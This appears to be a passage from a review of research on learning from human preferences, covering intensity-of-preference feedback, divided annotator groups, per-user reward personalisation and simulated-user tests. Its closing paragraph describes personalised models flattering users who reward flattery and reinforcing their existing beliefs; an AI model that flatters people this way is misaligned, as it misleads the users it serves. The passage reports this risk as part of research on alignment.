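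Developers can also collect information directly about how strongly people prefer one answer to the other. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) finds that models trained on such feedback get better ratings and score higher on preference benchmarks. It suggests asking people how much of a fixed budget they would pay for the better answer. A budget limits exaggeration because money spent on one comparison isn't available for the next.

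Even an accurate win rate doesn't show how divided people are. An output that half the population always chooses and half always rejects has the same win rate as one that leaves everybody undecided. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) modify the equilibrium game so that bad outcomes count for more than good ones. In their experiments, safety improved without a significant drop in the overall win rate. Their main method guards against losing badly to particular rivals, but the same formula can protect groups of annotators.

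### Learning what each user prefers

If the system in the star-rating example could identify each user, it could give A to the 60 and B to the 40. The mean rating would be 4.4, higher than either output gets alone. A pooled reward model can't do this. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal replies and another who prefers casual ones. Their choices cancel out, and both replies get nearly the same score.

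One user makes few choices, so data is scarce, and most methods describe each user by a handful of numbers and learn from the whole population what those numbers mean. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) starts with several expert models, each trained for a different quality, and uses a person's choices to estimate how to blend them. With 100 choices per simulated user, the blends won 91.7%, 77.1% and 64.3% of decided comparisons with an equal blend in three sets of tests. *PerSPL* (2026) adds a shared pool of unlabeled responses and predicts what each user would think of them, which requires first making scores comparable across prompts.

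Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, built a tutor with six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs or worked examples. Each student asks 24 questions and chooses between two answers each time. The system starts with a guess about the student's preferences based on earlier students' sessions and adjusts it after every choice. Both displayed answers count toward its score, so showing a student a worse answer as an experiment lowers the score. Compared with showing random styles, the system removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss.

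A language model played the students in that test. On a sample of choices, it agreed with one author 74% of the time and with another 73%, while the two authors agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) also uses simulated users, 200 in total, and chooses which of several language models should answer. Ten comparisons closed 29% of the gap to a system given each user's tastes in advance. Simulated users have stable tastes by design, so learning real users' tastes may take longer.

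Asking better questions can reduce the number of choices needed. In *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) have automatic checkers score each response on qualities such as accuracy and clarity. Suppose a user has accepted a loss of one point of clarity for a gain of two points of accuracy, and has also chosen a clearer answer over an equally accurate one. The system infers that the user would accept any combination of these trades, such as a gain of two points of accuracy with no loss of clarity, so it doesn't ask about those combinations. It asks about trades that the earlier choices don't settle, then updates the policy with online DPO.

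Personalisation also removes a safeguard against flattery. When a developer pools everyone's choices, people who dislike flattery can outvote those who enjoy it, but a system that learns from each user separately will flatter the users who choose flattery. Halpern and colleagues note a similar risk that personalised models will reinforce what people already believe. This risk has led some researchers to call for limits on how far a model may adapt.
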